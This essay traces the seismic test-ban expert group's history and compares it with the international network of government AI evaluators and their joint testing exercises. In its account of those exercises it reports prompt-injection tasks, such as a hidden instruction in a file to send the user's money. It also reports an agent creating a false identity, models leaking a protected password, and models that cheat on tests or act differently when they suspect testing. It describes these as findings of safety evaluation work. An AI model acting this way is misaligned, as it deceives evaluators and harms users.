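In 2013 Dahlman, who chaired the group for most of its life, explained why it had succeeded. The experts could begin early because governments did not regard the work as a promise to negotiate. The link to the CD put the experts in touch with diplomats and made it easier for governments to send people and pay for stations and trials. The group also had a long mandate and chose its own leaders. International bodies normally rotate the chair, but the GSE had only two chairmen in twenty years, which Dahlman thinks kept its work consistent. Most of that work took place outside Geneva, in national institutes where hundreds of people set up the stations and data centres for the tests. Dahlman and other former leaders of the group have since named the commitment of these institutes as the most important condition for its success.

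The history supports his point about promises. The United States kept sending experts after the Reagan administration declined to resume the three-power talks, and India took part from the first session without committing to sign any treaty that resulted. But because India had made no such commitment, the other governments had no leverage over it when it blocked the treaty in 1996, despite twenty years of technical cooperation.

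The long mandate explains the group's later years better than its early ones. The conference gave the group new terms of reference in May 1978 and again in August 1979, each time after the experts delivered a report. So for its first three years, the group had to show results to continue.

There is less evidence that the official link made governments spend money. The experts asked for digital stations in every report, yet most stations in the 1984 test still used paper or film. NORESS, the small Norwegian array that did the most to change the experts' ideas, was a joint project of Norway and the United States. Many of the countries in the third test joined only because another government paid. The link probably did more to increase participation than spending, since ten more countries joined the 1984 test after the group appealed for more to take part.

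The best outside evidence for having a standing group comes from Jacobson and Stein. Ten years before the GSE existed, they blamed the earlier failure partly on the lack of such a group. The effect of long service by the same leaders is harder to judge. Their long service may have helped the work, or governments may have allowed it because they thought it mattered little who chaired the seismologists' meetings.

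Nearly everyone who has written about the GSE at length belonged to it, including Dahlman, Ringdal and Console. Dahlman's list consists almost entirely of organisational matters, which the members could influence, and omits the change in Soviet policy. The historian Barth found that the scientists of the 1950s had split along national lines, so shared expertise alone does not explain the GSE's agreement. Like those scientists, the GSE's members were government appointees, but they avoided a similar split partly by leaving out the questions most likely to cause one, such as the yield of Soviet explosions and how good a network had to be.

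### What else was in their favour

The group also had American money, existing research programmes, a science with civilian uses and, from 1986, a more cooperative Soviet Union. Some of these advantages were there long before the GSE and others came later, which allows a rough comparison:

| Period | Standing expert group | Large American research budget | Moscow willing to share waveforms | Negotiations on a complete ban | Result |
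|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–75 | No | Yes | No | No | Better detection, no agreed system |
| 1976–85 | Yes | Yes | No | Among three powers, 1977–80 | A shared design, tested by telegram |
| 1986–93 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | A new design with waveforms, tested in 1991 |
| 1994–96 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the CD | A treaty with a list of stations |

American money was available throughout, so it cannot by itself explain why a shared design appeared only after 1976. By 1970 the Vela programme had given seismologists far better instruments, but governments still had no agreed plan for monitoring a ban together. The money does explain the scale of the last test. Without American spending on the Arlington centre, the GSE would have had a sound plan for a single data centre in 1996, but probably not a working centre that could process the whole world's data every day.

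The Soviet change of policy is a stronger alternative to the participants' account. The technical case for waveforms was not new in 1986, but Gorbachev now wanted a test ban. The private seismic stations in Kazakhstan and the joint measurements at the test sites in 1988 also went ahead without the GSE. Once the Soviet government wanted to prove that others could verify a ban, it evidently used any available channel. But neither project led to a system that other countries could join. The GSE already had a design that experts from both blocs supported, so the Soviet delegation only had to propose an addition.

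The national research programmes are difficult to separate from the participants' own explanation, because both concern the same institutes. It is doubtful whether the GSE set these institutes to work, since Sweden's defence researchers, the British seismologists at Blacknest and the staff of the large Norwegian array were all studying nuclear tests for their own governments before 1976. Basham's cheapest option for Canada needed no extra money, which indicates how little the GSE had to ask of a country that already had seismologists. The GSE did give these programmes a reason to make their data compatible. Membership did not make up for a country's shortage of seismologists or poor telephone lines.

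The group could also practise running the whole system every day without a nuclear explosion, because nearly all the events in the Arlington centre's bulletins were earthquakes and mine blasts. Earthquake research offered scientists a career, as Alva Myrdal had foreseen in 1962, and gave countries with no stake in nuclear policy a reason to run stations. Civilian seismology has kept growing since, and Dahlman reports that in some areas the many new research stations together monitor far better than the treaty's network can alone. He warns that a system whose methods are fixed by treaty may become obsolete. But civilian use did not overcome secrecy on its own. In the 1970s, even the informal exchange of earthquake readings stopped on days when the Soviet Union tested.

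We cannot tell from one case how much each of these causes mattered. The most likely reading is that politics determined when the experts could improve the design and when governments would adopt it, and that there was one agreed design to adopt because of the standing group.

### Study as a substitute for a ban

A less favorable interpretation is that expert study suited governments that did not want a ban. They could point to their seismologists in Geneva and go on testing, and between 1976 and 1994 they carried out hundreds of nuclear explosions. President Reagan's letter of congratulation at the opening of NORESS in 1985 fits this interpretation well, because he could praise a better way of checking a test-ban treaty without reversing his administration's decision not to negotiate one.

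Van der Vink and Paine (1993) make a related charge in *The Politics of Verification*. They conclude that the superpowers' verification talks from 1982 to 1990 showed how people can misuse technical arguments for a political end, in this case continued testing. The talks renegotiated how to verify two treaties, one that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons and a companion treaty on explosions for civil engineering. Neither treaty was in force, though the two governments had observed both since 1977. Van der Vink and Paine grant that the talks produced better procedures, changed attitudes to Soviet compliance and set useful precedents. Paine was not a neutral observer, because he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had arranged the private stations in Kazakhstan. But the seismologist Lynn Sykes, who testified at five or more hearings in Congress, had a similar complaint.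 He recalled in Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts* that he had seen people do "horrendous things" with the test ban.

In the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit, American officials declared the existing means of verification inadequate and wanted better ones before ratifying. But the GSE never judged whether monitoring was adequate, so no government could claim to be waiting for its judgment. This also put supporters of a ban at a disadvantage, because the group never told governments that monitoring had become good enough. The independent seismologists whom SIPRI brought together in the late 1960s had been freer to give a figure for what a modest network could detect.

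The charge also depends on governments having been more likely to negotiate without the group. The years from 1963 to 1975 count against this. There was no standing group then and no negotiation either, and governments that wanted to test kept doing so at the same pace without needing seismologists as an excuse.

The participants reply that the work was ready when politics changed. The GSE's plan and its running data centre clearly saved the negotiators time and money. How much this mattered to the treaty is less certain, because the negotiators also adopted three methods that had never had a comparable trial. Without the GSE there would probably still have been a treaty in 1996, but the negotiators would have been less certain what its seismic stations could detect, and the engineers in Vienna would have had more to find out.

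### A scientific group for nuclear disarmament

If good organisation was the main reason for the GSE's success, people should be able to repeat that success on another subject. They have tried mostly with nuclear disarmament verification, which means checking that a state has taken apart the warheads it promised to give up and has not kept the material for new ones.

In 2013 Dahlman proposed an International Scientific Network, open to scientists and institutes from every country. Each node would cover one field or application, with one or two experts in charge, and a small secretariat would connect the nodes. Nodes might study seals that reveal tampering, satellite images, or sensors that can quickly check containers in a port that handles 10,000 to 20,000 a day. He had seen something similar work. In 2008 the treaty organisation's secretariat in Vienna invited scientists to assess its monitoring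 system, and a year later more than 600 people from 100 countries met to discuss over 200 studies. Few of the scientists had done their research solely for the treaty, but much of it proved useful. Data-mining specialists and seismologists needed several meetings to understand each other.

Dahlman's proposal conflicted with his own account of the GSE. He had credited the group's official link with bringing in governments and their money, but his proposed network would have had no such link because, as he acknowledged, no political forum covered the whole subject. The 2008 project is weak evidence that scientists could manage without an official link, since a treaty organisation supported it.

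VERTIC, the British organisation that had tracked down China's test in 1993, returned to the idea of a government mandate. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) reports on workshops in Vienna and Pretoria that April, the first two of four. These two workshops brought together 33 researchers, diplomats and policymakers from eleven countries, half of them from governments. The participants wanted the UN General Assembly to create the group, so that every state would have a stake in it whatever its position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would be scientists from countries with and without nuclear weapons. The participants wanted a mandate loose enough for each government to reconcile with its own policy, whether it wanted to abolish nuclear weapons at once or step by step.

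They found it harder to say what the group would work on. A test ban forbids one kind of event, and the GSE only had to find ways to detect it. Disarmament involves many kinds of material, equipment and buildings, some of them highly secret. The participants thought that someone would first have to decide which stage the group should study: dismantling warheads, disposing of the material or accounting for it.

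The workshops also concluded that the GSE had shown that technical preparation before negotiations was possible and useful. This does not independently confirm the participants' account, because VERTIC took its main lessons from Dahlman's article and the workshops' conclusion closely follows his wording. VERTIC went further and described the GSE's research as unconnected to political negotiations, but the Swedish members had kept controversial matters out of the discussion in 1977 for the sake of the three-power talks, and the Soviet members had wanted to delay a trial until a treaty was in force.

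Meanwhile, in December 2016, the General Assembly had voted 175 to none to request a more conventional body, a group of governmental experts, which the UN often convenes to study a subject and make recommendations. One group met in 2018 and 2019 and another in 2022 and 2023. The second adopted its final report by consensus. Open Nuclear Network, a research organisation whose director attended, expected the report to guide later work.

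The consensus was more limited than it looked. The Russian Federation's *Российский вклад в доклад Генсекретаря ООН 80-й сессии ГА ООН*, its reply to a later UN request for views, stresses that the report records unresolved disagreements. The experts could not agree whether anyone should develop verification methods before negotiations, whether to train people in more countries, or whether to set up a permanent scientific and technical group. The European Union's *EU Statement on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2026) describes the same report as reflecting broad consensus on many political, technical and operational aspects. Both descriptions can be true, because the experts agreed on a text that included their disagreements. The GSE had also reported by consensus, but its members were agreeing on a telegram format and a station network, while the UN experts were still debating whether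 work of that kind should begin.

### A group on paper

Supporters of a scientific group then turned to majority voting. On 24 December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024) by 164 votes to 1, with one abstention. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on creating such a group (Biontino, 2024, *UN Committee Adopts Verification to Advance Nuclear Disarmament*). The European Union noted that all its members, which include nuclear-armed France, had voted for it in committee.

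A year later Brazil and Norway proposed establishing the group. The Assembly agreed by 170 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). The United States voted against in committee, and Russia, given its written objections, was probably the other opponent. The resolution, as reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), invites the CD to reflect on the group's eventual report and puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly session that opened in September 2026. VERTIC had hoped that such a group could start in the early 2020s. In August 2026 the European Union still described the group as an opportunity to develop expertise, not as a source of results.

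The Russian Federation objects in principle to preparing verification methods before a treaty is negotiated. It argues that the right methods depend on what the treaty requires, so negotiators have to work them out along with the rest of the treaty. It adds that useful methods depend on details of how states build, store and move their warheads, which nuclear powers cannot share with states that have none. It concludes that a group with both kinds of state would either imitate verification without real knowledge or risk leaking secrets that could help others build a bomb.

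The GSE is a counterexample to the first argument, since its members designed most of a seismic network long before the CD negotiated. But they knew roughly what a test ban would prohibit. The argument about secrecy is stronger for warheads than it was for seismology, because a seismogram of an earthquake reveals nothing about how to build a weapon. Britain and Norway have worked for years on ways for inspectors to confirm that a warhead has been dismantled without learning its design, and the European Union cites a Franco-German exercise and other joint projects as evidence that countries can do this safely. These projects partly answer the worry about leaks, but it is still uncertain what a future treaty would require.

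The United States, which had paid the most for the GSE's last test, voted against the group's closest imitation, objecting to the cost. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the US delegate said that his government shared the goal of better verification but could not support such an expensive process when budgets were tight. He also said that the obstacle to disarmament was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements", and blamed China and Russia for refusing serious arms control.

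Egypt voted for the group, but its delegate raised the old suspicion about expert study, warning that nuclear powers might use the discussion of verification as another pretext for delaying disarmament. In *1C*, a statement to the same committee, Norway gave the usual reply that such work "does not replace disarmament – it enables it".

The new group has an official mandate, and joining it does not commit a state to disarm, so it shares two of the advantages that Dahlman credited for the GSE's success. It lacks the support of the two governments with the largest nuclear arsenals, and it has no equivalent of the thousands of earthquakes that the seismologists could practise on. It also lacks a parent body that is ready to negotiate. As of August 2026, the CD, which created the GSE by consensus in 1976, had still not agreed on a programme of work that would lead to negotiations.

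## Governments build a network of AI evaluators, 2023 to 2026

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed a network to improve the testing of artificial intelligence, while UN delegates were still debating an expert group on nuclear disarmament. The network's members are government institutes and offices that carry out AI evaluations. These tests inform decisions about an AI system's risks by measuring what it can do or how it behaves. An evaluator might check whether a system can help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) considers government institutes well suited to such sensitive tests because they combine technical skill with a connection to the rest of government.

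### From national institutes to a network

Britain launched the first AI safety institute in November 2023, when it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, Japan and Singapore soon followed, and the EU set up an AI office with a safety unit, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. On 21 May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. In its announcement, the UK government described the statement as a commitment to launch an international network.

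The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists Germany and Italy among the signatories, but they took part only through the EU when the Network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024. Kenya, which had not signed in Seoul, became a founding member along with Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The membership was the same in July 2026.

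China is the most important country outside the Network. Adan and colleagues list it and the United Arab Emirates among the non-members that develop AI close to the frontier. They thought the United States and its allies might be reluctant to include the Chinese government, and suggested admitting individual Chinese researchers or university centres as associates or observers.

In its founding mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four areas of work: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, common practices for testing it, shared approaches to interpreting the tests, and help for countries in every region to take part. The plans for all four contain the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member has to share a result or accept another's. The statement does not give the Network the right to examine a company's model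 or the power to declare one unsafe, and it does not mention a treaty or the United Nations.

Adan and colleagues, writing just before the San Francisco meeting, described the Network as more a gathering of separate bodies than a single organization. It did not set standards, and it had no written procedure for admitting members or making decisions. They thought it could lend technical expertise to UN efforts such as a planned scientific panel on AI. They also expected difficulty in sharing results, because companies were allowing institutes to test their models voluntarily and might stop if the findings went to ten governments, and because some findings would involve national security.

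The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, the United States became the Network's first chair, and governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, not for running the Network. Members also agreed on six qualities that a risk assessment should have, including that others could reproduce it. Their first joint test, finished just before the meeting, had already shown that reproducing results would be hard.

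### Three institutes test the same model, November 2024

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's large language model Llama 3.1 405B to find out whether separate teams would get the same score. Anyone can download the model, so all three could test the same one. They used public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, though they knew that two of these were probably too easy to be very informative about a leading model.

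At first the teams' results did not match. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but the Americans measured 96.4 per cent correct and the Singaporeans 89.9. The teams then shared their code and read through the model's answers together. According to the pilot report of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the scores differed because the teams' programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and the teams set different limits on response length. A model that reaches the limit halfway through its reasoning gets no credit for a problem it could have solved. After the teams debugged the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

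| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score, %) | How the team prompted the model on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it gives. The gap of more than nine points between the British and American scores came from the prompts, not from a programming error. The teams had deliberately written different prompts, and the Americans had spent extra time improving theirs. Because the teams varied the examples,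 reasoning and instructions all at once, the results do not show how much each contributed.

None of the three SQuAD2.0 scores is wrong. The American score is closer to what the model can do with skilled help, and the other two are closer to what an ordinary user would get. A government worried about misuse would want the American score, while a company choosing a chatbot might want one of the others. Two institutes could therefore honestly report scores for the same model that would support different decisions.

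The American team also tested the model in 14 languages. It did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had given its worked examples only in English, which may have worsened the model's performance in the other languages. Members concluded that they needed native speakers and should write down their methods before testing.

### Ten languages and a machine judge, February 2025

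The members agreed on methods before the second exercise, and Singapore's institute ran most of the tests. It tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Every member except the United States took part. They translated a set of 699 English prompts, producing more than 6,000 translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model ignores its safeguards. Some prompts were harmless, to test whether the models would refuse those too.

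A third language model, acting as judge, marked each response as acceptable or not. Native speakers at the members' institutes then marked the responses too, and the results use their marks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that on average 85.1 per cent of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. It does not specify which model received which score. Most other languages scored slightly below English, within about 10 to 15 per cent. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest.

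The machine judge was less reliable than it first appeared. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of responses in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin, although its own scores were fairly similar across languages. The disagreement rate was above 5 per cent in six of the ten languages. Disagreements arose most often when the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful advice and the judge detected only the warning. In a French test, a model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it could not reveal the password but could confirm that it was not "Delta012". The judge marked the password as protected, although the reply contained it.

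The human verdicts had weaknesses as well. Most languages had few reviewers, and some reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same response again. Translation also changed what a prompt tested. One prompt asked for help breaching the copyright of a poem by T. S. Eliot, but the Canadian reviewer pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. The models rarely answered Cantonese prompts fully in Cantonese, and one replied entirely in English half the time.

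Running the tests in one place removed most of the technical differences that had caused trouble in November, but separate teams no longer checked each other's scores. Only Australia and Japan reran tests on their own systems, in Mandarin and Japanese, to see whether the computing environment affected the results. The published results come from a single run per language, after trial runs in a few languages had given consistent results.

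The arrangement also left some members with little say. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of African evaluation projects, classifies Kenya's role as "extractive collaboration". Kenya marked the Kiswahili responses and wrote the chapter on them, but it did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. The criticism is fair for this exercise, though it also applies to most other members.

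Britain led a separate strand on hacking skills, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes. It ran Mistral Large ten times on each of 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark. It also gave the model 40 practical hacking tasks, in English and Korean. The United States contributed to the analysis. All the teams read the results with the same British software, Inspect. They found that agreeing on prompts beforehand saved much of the time they had spent comparing logs in November.

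### Agents, July 2025

The third exercise tested AI agents, which are systems that plan a course of action and carry it out with tools such as e-mail or a web browser. An evaluator therefore has to examine a whole chain of actions. The Network published the results on 17 July 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025), around the time its directors met in Vancouver. An American representative attended the meeting, according to the department, but the United States was again the only member not listed as having conducted the tests.

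Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was new, and Cantonese and Malay were dropped. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but exposed the agent to a hidden instruction, such as one in a file to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group was innocent but easy to carry out unsafely, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password. The tools were simulated, so the agents could not do real damage.

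Since February, the members had switched from one machine judge to two, and had taken the judges' verdicts off the human reviewers' main worksheet so that the verdicts would not influence the reviewers. Reviewers now also recorded whether an agent had invented facts or contradicted itself. Kenya played a larger part in the design, and wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 per cent for the larger agent and 23 per cent for the smaller. These are much lower than the rates for conversation in February, but the models and tasks were different. A failure did not always mean that the agent had done harm, because an agent could also fail an innocent task by refusing it or using a tool incorrectly. In English, about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks failed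 in one of these ways. France concluded that a single pass rate for all three kinds of task was extremely hard to interpret.

Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. Canada's reviewers found that agents working in Farsi often started a harmful task and left it half done because they could not operate the translated tools. The reviewers expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

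The machine judges did worse than in February. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the humans in 15 to 36 per cent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. They were usually too lenient. Some of the agents seemed to notice that they were in a simulation. One created a false identity and used it to apply for a social security number, while advising the user to run such simulations responsibly.

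The British-led strand on hacking was the closest the Network has come to a controlled experiment on its own methods. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI office ran two downloadable models, labelled E and F, on 79 tasks from a benchmark called Intercode and 40 harder ones from Cybench. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, the same tools and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. Each team then changed one setting at a time. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results.

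Most of the changes made little difference. Rewording the instructions had no significant effect, and neither did removing one tool, partly because the agents found ways to work without it. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81 per cent of its failed attempts on Cybench, but doubling the limit hardly helped because the model mostly repeated itself. The choice of benchmark mattered far more. Model E solved about two thirds of the Intercode tasks but about a tenth of those in Cybench.

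Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected only one of the models. In the detailed results, Model E got worse at high temperatures and Model F did not, although the report's summary reverses the two. South Korea found no significant effect when it varied the temperature of the larger agent in the fraud and leaks tests. A setting that is harmless for one model can therefore distort another's score, so evaluators have to check each model separately.

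Faulty test environments were a bigger problem than the settings. A keyword search found signs of a fault, such as a missing file or a broken connection, in 13 per cent of Model E's failures and 40 per cent of Model F's. In one task the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues think a more capable model would probably have found a way around most such faults. For these two models, though, the faults may have led the teams to underestimate the agents' hacking ability, which is a dangerous mistake.

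### A new name and a British coordinator

In December 2025 the American institute hosted the members in San Diego, where the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December, describes the change as a new focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as Network Coordinator. The new name left out the word "safety". Two leading members had also dropped the word from their names, becoming the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States.

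The American government had also changed how it described its purpose. The 2024 mission statement referred to AI that benefits all of humanity. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI's aims in the Network are to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will keep advocating for American interests. The change was not a complete break, because the American announcement of the founding meeting had also mentioned maintaining the country's lead in AI. But the Network is unlikely to invite China soon if one of its main members uses it to counter authoritarian influence.

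The members published their points of agreement on 13 February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight. For example, evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat it, state how uncertain the results are and take account of different languages. These four principles are modest, but the Network's own exercises had given it reasons for each.

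The five open questions were harder. Members had not settled whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm, or what to test first when money and staff are short. They were unsure how much to publish when a detailed method could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. They disagreed about how flexible a standard report form should be. They had also not agreed on how to test a complete AI system, with its tools and safeguards, rather than just the model inside it.

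Individual members then published answers to some of these questions. Canada, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, argued for giving readers enough information to understand and trust a result, with an exception for sensitive details such as test questions on chemical or biological weapons. France advised evaluators with few resources to begin by asking which decision a test would inform and what result would change it. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems.

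### The guidance of July 2026

The Network, whose new initials are NAAIMES, completed its first best-practice document around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who test models for businesses and governments. It covers tests that a program or another language model marks, and it assumes that the evaluator uses an existing benchmark. It builds on a draft standard from NIST, so the American institute strongly influenced the content even though Britain coordinated the work.

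An evaluator who follows it first writes down the purpose of the test and exactly what it is meant to measure. The evaluator then looks for a benchmark that measures this, reads some of the questions, and checks that they are neither too easy nor too hard for the models being tested. The evaluator should also consider whether the questions may have been in a model's training data, which would inflate its score.

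The evaluator then decides how to put the questions to the model. The guidance resolves the November 2024 disagreement over SQuAD2.0 about how to do this. Evaluators must mark every model the same way. They should also use the same prompts if they want to compare how models respond to them, but may adapt the prompts to each model if they want to know the most it can do.

Adapting the prompts creates a temptation to keep adjusting them until the score looks good. The guidance therefore tells evaluators to divide the questions into three separate sets: two to five for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting the prompts and settings, and 20 to 30 per cent that they do not look at until the final test. This prevents them from tuning a prompt to the very questions that produce the published score, but it costs precision. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and the evaluator keeps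 back a quarter of them, or 50. If the model answers half of those correctly, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07

or seven percentage points, so the 95 per cent margin of error is about 14 points either way. With all 200 questions it would be about seven. The guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions matters more than the share, which is good advice for anyone with a small benchmark.

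Before the full run, evaluators should try the test on a few questions to catch faults. They should keep complete records of the model's inputs and outputs, its version, its hosting company, all the settings and whether its safeguards were on. A hosting company may run a model in a compressed form that performs worse, so a score far below the developer's own is a reason to investigate. The Japanese results of February 2025 show why people should check a representative sample of the verdicts when a language model marks the answers.

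Evaluators should also read the model's answers, because cheating may not be visible in the score. Some models look up the answers online or delete the part of a test that they are failing. Others behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. If a model writes that it thinks it is being tested, the evaluator should report this with the result. But a model may also suspect this without writing it, and according to the guidance, researchers do not yet know how to measure that.

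The document does not cover agents, attempts to break through a model's safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps a person do harm. It also excludes the interpretation of results, although shared approaches to interpretation were one of the Network's four original aims. Much of what the second and third exercises tested is therefore outside its scope. It applies best to the kind of test that three institutes ran in November 2024, when they asked a model questions with known answers and marked its responses by computer.

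The members presumably began with automated tests because they could agree on them and because new evaluators are likely to run such tests first. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) recommends them for comparing models at scale. They are less useful to a government that wants to know whether an agent could break into a computer network. In UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), written after the Seoul meeting, the Network promises further guidance, particularly on agents.

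## How far the comparison with AI evaluators holds

People who look for a nuclear precedent for AI agreements usually choose the IAEA, whose inspectors check that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. For example, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 of the agency's tools. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws on five international arrangements, none of which is the test ban. Writers who do use the test ban as a precedent mostly refer to its sensor network. Only one published article appears to propose the GSE as a model.

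### Who has drawn lessons from the test ban

That article is by Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) cites the GSE as evidence that shared technical testing can come before political agreement. Daley calls the GSE an "imperfect model" because its work took two decades and relied on existing arms control infrastructure. His AI version would run in short cycles that the participants could revise, and it might begin with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. It would test ways to monitor the computers that train AI models: what a monitoring system can detect, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. The Network's subject is different, namely what the models can do.

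Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, treats the test-ban sensors as one of three kinds of nuclear verification. He finds no known major failure in the strongest system of each kind, but he was writing before the American allegation about June 2020, which the sensors could not settle. His proposal is also about hardware. He wants engineers to develop ways to check AI chips without exposing secrets, and governments to build a limited verification system early, because all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones.

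*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes a Global AI Monitoring Network that borrows from two treaty bodies. The three researchers, who worked with a database of 33 arms control treaties, take the network's architecture from the test ban and its institutional model from the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. The network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and an unusual reading would automatically trigger an inspection. Under the test-ban treaty, a government has to make the accusation. The researchers give a good reason for departing from this, which is that states rarely accuse a country that has a powerful ally.

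In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also cites the sensor network as evidence that technology makes agreements possible. The history supports a weaker claim. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor about as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, but no ban followed. When states signed the treaty in 1996, most of its network did not exist. Janet Egan, the other guest, argues that governments need not agree yet on what to control, as long as the technology is ready when they do, which is closer to the GSE's experience. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* likewise concludes that investing in verification now can shape what is politically possible later.

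None of these sources compares the GSE in detail with the government institutes that test AI models, so any judgment of how well they match is an inference from their histories.

### Mandates and members

The GSE worked for a body that could negotiate a treaty, and the Network does not. Dahlman thinks this kind of link matters. From later scientific work on the test ban, he concluded that complex verification problems need a framework, a coordinating mechanism and long-term engagement, and that substantial progress could not be expected from ad hoc meetings and publications alone. The Network has a coordinator, but its members have promised one another very little, and it has no right to examine anyone's model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee compulsory audits of any AI development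 above a threshold of computing power.

Working without a mandate is faster. The GSE took eight years from its creation to its first global test. The Network's members finished their first joint exercise before they had formally met and published the results of the third eight months later. A mandate from a consensus body also gives every member of that body a veto. So far, the lack of a mandate has not stopped the evaluators from learning how to test together, but it will matter more when they have results that a government would rather ignore.

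China's absence is the more serious difference. The United States controls about three quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to a UN scientific panel's preliminary report, as covered by The Next Web (2026). An agreement that left out either country would achieve little. The Soviet Union also missed the GSE's first session, and China stayed away for about ten years, so a slow start need not mean failure. But both could take up a seat whenever they chose, whereas China has no seat in the Network, and the American institute says one of its aims there is to counter authoritarian influence.

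China has a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a group of internationally connected people in China who wanted a body that could join global discussions of AI risk and still fit China's domestic politics. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts an AI safety dialogue between the US and China among the most important results of the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in May 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want this dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiation. Citing a stalled 2024 meeting in Geneva, they also want each side to send both senior officials and technical experts. The delegations to the Conference of Experts in 1958 were similarly mismatched.

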